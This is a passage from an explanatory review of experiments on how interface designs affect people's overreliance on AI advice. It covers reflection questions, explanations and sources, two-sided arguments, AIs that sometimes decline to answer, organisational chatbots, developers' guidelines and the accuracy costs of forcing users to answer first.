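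An interface can also interrupt people after the AI has answered. Ghosh and colleagues tried this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written drafts, such as a news summary and an analysis of product reviews. Each draft came with the plan the AI had followed. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, for example a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

Before giving their final verdict, some participants had to say what the AI had assumed at one step of the plan. Others had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

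People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who imagined changes accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they rejected sound drafts. The paper's claim that the question about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the "what if" question, which may have increased overreliance.

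The paper's adjusted results conflict with its unadjusted ones. The group asked to look for assumptions had the highest unadjusted accuracy, but after adjusting for differences between people and tasks, the paper reports that this group was less likely than the control group to give accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45). The adjusted results also reverse the order of the other groups and make drafts with errors look easier to judge than drafts without them. A likely explanation is that the statistical model estimated the odds of a mistake, and the paper reported them as the odds of a correct answer. If so, the question about assumptions helped compared with no question, but only a corrected analysis could settle it.

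The questions did not measurably increase people's overall workload. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful even though it had worse results, so a company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably pick the wrong one.

### Sources, questions and arguments on both sides

Adding an explanation often makes people accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. One task was to find the way out of a maze. An explanation is worth using if it lets people trace the AI's route quickly, but if checking the route is as hard as finding one, they may as well trust the AI or solve the maze themselves.

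Links to sources can also make checking easier. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. People who got explanations also rated the answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, add that sources also encouraged reliance on right answers, so they are one of the few changes that seem to help people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones. They also warn that an AI can make up its sources, so a link helps only if the reader opens it.

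Making people work out the answer has been less successful. In an experiment by Bo and colleagues with 400 participants, one version of an AI gave advice that implied the answer without stating it, another highlighted words for which the model's uncertainty was high, and a third carried a constant disclaimer. Blanchard and colleagues report that all three reduced overreliance in at least some cases but generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. In a study that *AI Watchdog* cites, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more, perhaps because people can find a mistake only in a step they can see.

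An AI can also put its reasons as questions. Instead of telling a user that an argument for magnesium is flawed because it relies on one person's experience, a chatbot could ask, "If one person slept better after taking magnesium, does it follow that most people would?" In 2023, Danry and colleagues tested such questions by asking participants to judge the logic of statements. Participants recognised flawed statements better with the questions than with ordinary explanations. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that such questions help people spot flawed claims, and distinguishes them from the clarifying questions a chatbot asks to find out what the user wants. However, the AI in the 2023 experiment was always right. A question based on a mistake could lead someone to the wrong conclusion and make her feel that she had reasoned her way to it.

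An AI can also give the evidence for and against a claim and leave the verdict to the user. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, only an explanation with arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The chatbot introduced late in Zhi and colleagues' study may have worked partly in this way, since it gave people arguments they had left out. But two-sided evidence can mislead if one side is much stronger. For example, giving three reasons to think the Earth is round and three to think it is flat can make the two claims look equally well supported.

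Showing users answers from two AIs doesn't always help their judgement, because agreement between the AIs can persuade them even when both are wrong. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering quiz questions, teams switched to the right answer 82 per cent of the time when both AIs gave it, but only 45 per cent when the AIs disagreed and one was right. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer of their own more than 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.7 per cent overall.

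The kind of explanation a user needs also depends on what she wants to know. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) compares highlighted words, written reasons and step-by-step reasoning, and argues that no single form suits every task. Sun distinguishes between whether an explanation makes sense to people, whether it helps them, and whether it reflects how the model reached its answer. A written reason can be clear and persuasive but have little to do with the model's process. That matters if a user wants to know whether she can trust the model on the next question. But if she only wants to know whether magnesium helps people sleep, she needs evidence about magnesium, however the model reached its answer.

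### Showing writers how much they took from an AI

People who write with a chatbot's help might not notice how much of their text came from it. Welzel and Vincent built an editor to make this visible. Writers paste in any AI text they consult, and bars in a side panel show how closely their draft matches it in features such as wording, structure and tone, updating as they type.

Four students tried the editor while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump when she pasted in some text, and another tried to bring the bars down. A third had the opposite reaction, saying, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel." The editor made these students more aware of what they were using, but the study did not test whether it made their writing more accurate or their views more independent.

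The bars measure how similar two texts are, so a writer can lower them by rewording a false claim without questioning it. Rewording could even do harm, since people are especially likely to forget that an idea came from an AI if they wrote the sentence themselves. The panel's list of saved AI text might be more useful than the bars, because a writer could use it later to look up where an idea came from.

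Welzel and Vincent's main experiment suggests that giving writers less text might help keep their judgement engaged. They asked 47 people to write two pieces about an O. Henry short story, with an AI suggestion for at least one piece. When the suggestion was a complete answer, people's writing became more like it in wording, structure and tone. When it was an outline, only the tone became measurably more similar. But the complete answers were always for an analytical task and the outlines for a creative one, so the task could explain the difference. All the suggestions were also accurate, so copying them did not spread errors.

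### AI that sometimes declines to answer

Developers may want an AI to stay silent when it is unsure or has little to add. Wolczynski and colleagues tested whether this changes how people respond to the advice it does give. They had 455 people make eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their minds. They never found out whether they had been right.

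One group got advice on every question. For the other group, the AI replied "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. These participants had learned at the start that the AI would advise only when it judged that its input would help. On the last two questions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant had not picked.

| Accepted the advice on the last two questions | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
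|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Silence made confident people more receptive. The fall among everyone else could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions was significant. About a quarter of the participants were in the confident group, so across the whole sample the average effect was only about

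0.25 × 15.1 − 0.75 × 5.3 ≈ −0.2 percentage points.

A company that looked only at the average would conclude that declining to answer had no effect on how people took its other advice. It also could not predict the effect from people's ability, because participants' actual performance on the questions did not explain their reactions.

Confident people seem to have stayed interested in the AI's advice when it sometimes declined to give any. When their first answer was wrong, those who always got advice accepted it 56.7 per cent of the time early on and 41.4 per cent later. With an AI that sometimes declined, acceptance rose from 60.6 to 67.2 per cent. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, since confident people have to reconcile each recommendation with their own judgement. Confident people reported about a fifth less effort when the AI sometimes declined, but the researchers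 estimate that this raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, about 15 per cent of the total rise, so most of the rise is still unexplained.

The AI's advice in this experiment was always good, so accepting more of it could not hurt. The experiment therefore does not show whether people would also accept more bad advice from an AI that they believe speaks only when it has something useful to add. It also does not show the main benefit of declining to give advice, because the AI declined at random rather than when it was likely to be wrong. If the AI in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz had said it did not know, people would probably have given the correct answers that they missed by following it.

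### Chatbots that speak for an organisation

People also get AI advice from organisations, such as a hospital's assistant or an airline's chatbot, and may assume that the organisation has checked the answers. Blanchard and colleagues argue that research on these chatbots should measure scepticism, checking and reliance separately. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can take magnesium with her other medicine. She might take the tablets because she never doubted the answer, because she doubted it but didn't check, or because she checked the leaflet and misread it. Each of these problems needs a different solution.

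Most research can't distinguish these cases. In a table of 18 studies, Blanchard and colleagues mark all 18 as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two scepticism. Few of the studies involved an organisation's own chatbot, so it is unclear whether a company's name makes people less careful. None compared risky topics with less risky ones, so they don't show whether people check a medical answer more carefully than one about opening hours.

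General warnings had weak and mixed effects in these studies, as they did for biased writing assistants, but specific warnings look more promising. In work by Cabrera and colleagues, descriptions of where an AI tends to fail helped people find its errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. An airline could therefore do better by telling customers that its chatbot often gets refund deadlines wrong than by telling them that it can make mistakes. However, the airline would have to know where its chatbot fails and be willing to disclose this.

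Companies have a legal reason to keep users' judgement engaged. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer misleading information, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. A company that promotes its chatbot as reliable may also cancel out its own disclaimer.

### What developers say they want

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how their models should treat a user's judgement. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude, and to respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. Anthropic accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models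 to help people make their own decisions, to present different viewpoints on contested questions, and never to steer users towards an agenda of the model's own.

The instructions about balance fit the evidence that two-sided explanations help. But both documents mainly govern what a model says, and some of the clearest effects on people's thinking depend on when they see it. A user who gets a balanced answer immediately could still come up with fewer arguments of her own than if she had started alone. Neither document requires a model to wait until the user has tried, and that makes sense for people in a hurry.

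None of the experiments described here measured whether a model follows these instructions. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations comes closest, but a chatbot can avoid distorting a student's beliefs and still do her thinking for her. A direct test would compare models on whether their users can explain a conclusion afterwards and still reject wrong answers. To apply Anthropic's standard, researchers would also have to ask users weeks later whether they were glad to have relied on the model.

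### When a design withholds a good answer

An adult who asks a chatbot which supplement to take might reasonably object to having to guess first, since she may not want to get better at choosing supplements. Designs like this can also make people less accurate, because the added friction usually leads them to reject some right answers along with some wrong ones.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time. A forcing design makes people accept its wrong answers 20 percentage points less often and its right answers 5 points less often. Their accuracy changes by

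0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 5 = −2.5 points.

The design does more good than harm only if the AI is right less than 80 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a design that helped with an unreliable AI could be harmful with a better one, even if people responded to it in the same way.

People already ignore some good advice from AI. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* missed 3.9 per cent of the chances for an AI to correct them and were misled in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had been right. These rates are shares of different totals, so they do not show which mistake was more common. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical experiment with 1,298 people in which language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people who used their ordinary resources.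 These users needed help to get a good answer from the AI and recognise it, and extra obstacles could have made that harder.

One kind of mistake may do more harm than the other, so accuracy isn't the only consideration. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), which concerns community health workers in India, argues that following a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. A worker who rejects good advice can still rely on her training and supervisors, but one who follows bad advice may give a patient the wrong dose. In the calculation above, the design would still be worth using if following a wrong answer did more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But if the AI is right that a child needs to go to hospital, rejecting its advice could be just as dangerous as following bad advice.

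A chatbot could let users choose whether it asks for their own answer before giving one. A student might turn this setting on for an essay, and a nurse might leave it off during a busy shift. Giving users the choice would address most of the objection that asking first is paternalistic. However, the people who copy the most might not turn it on, since those who do may already like to think questions through.
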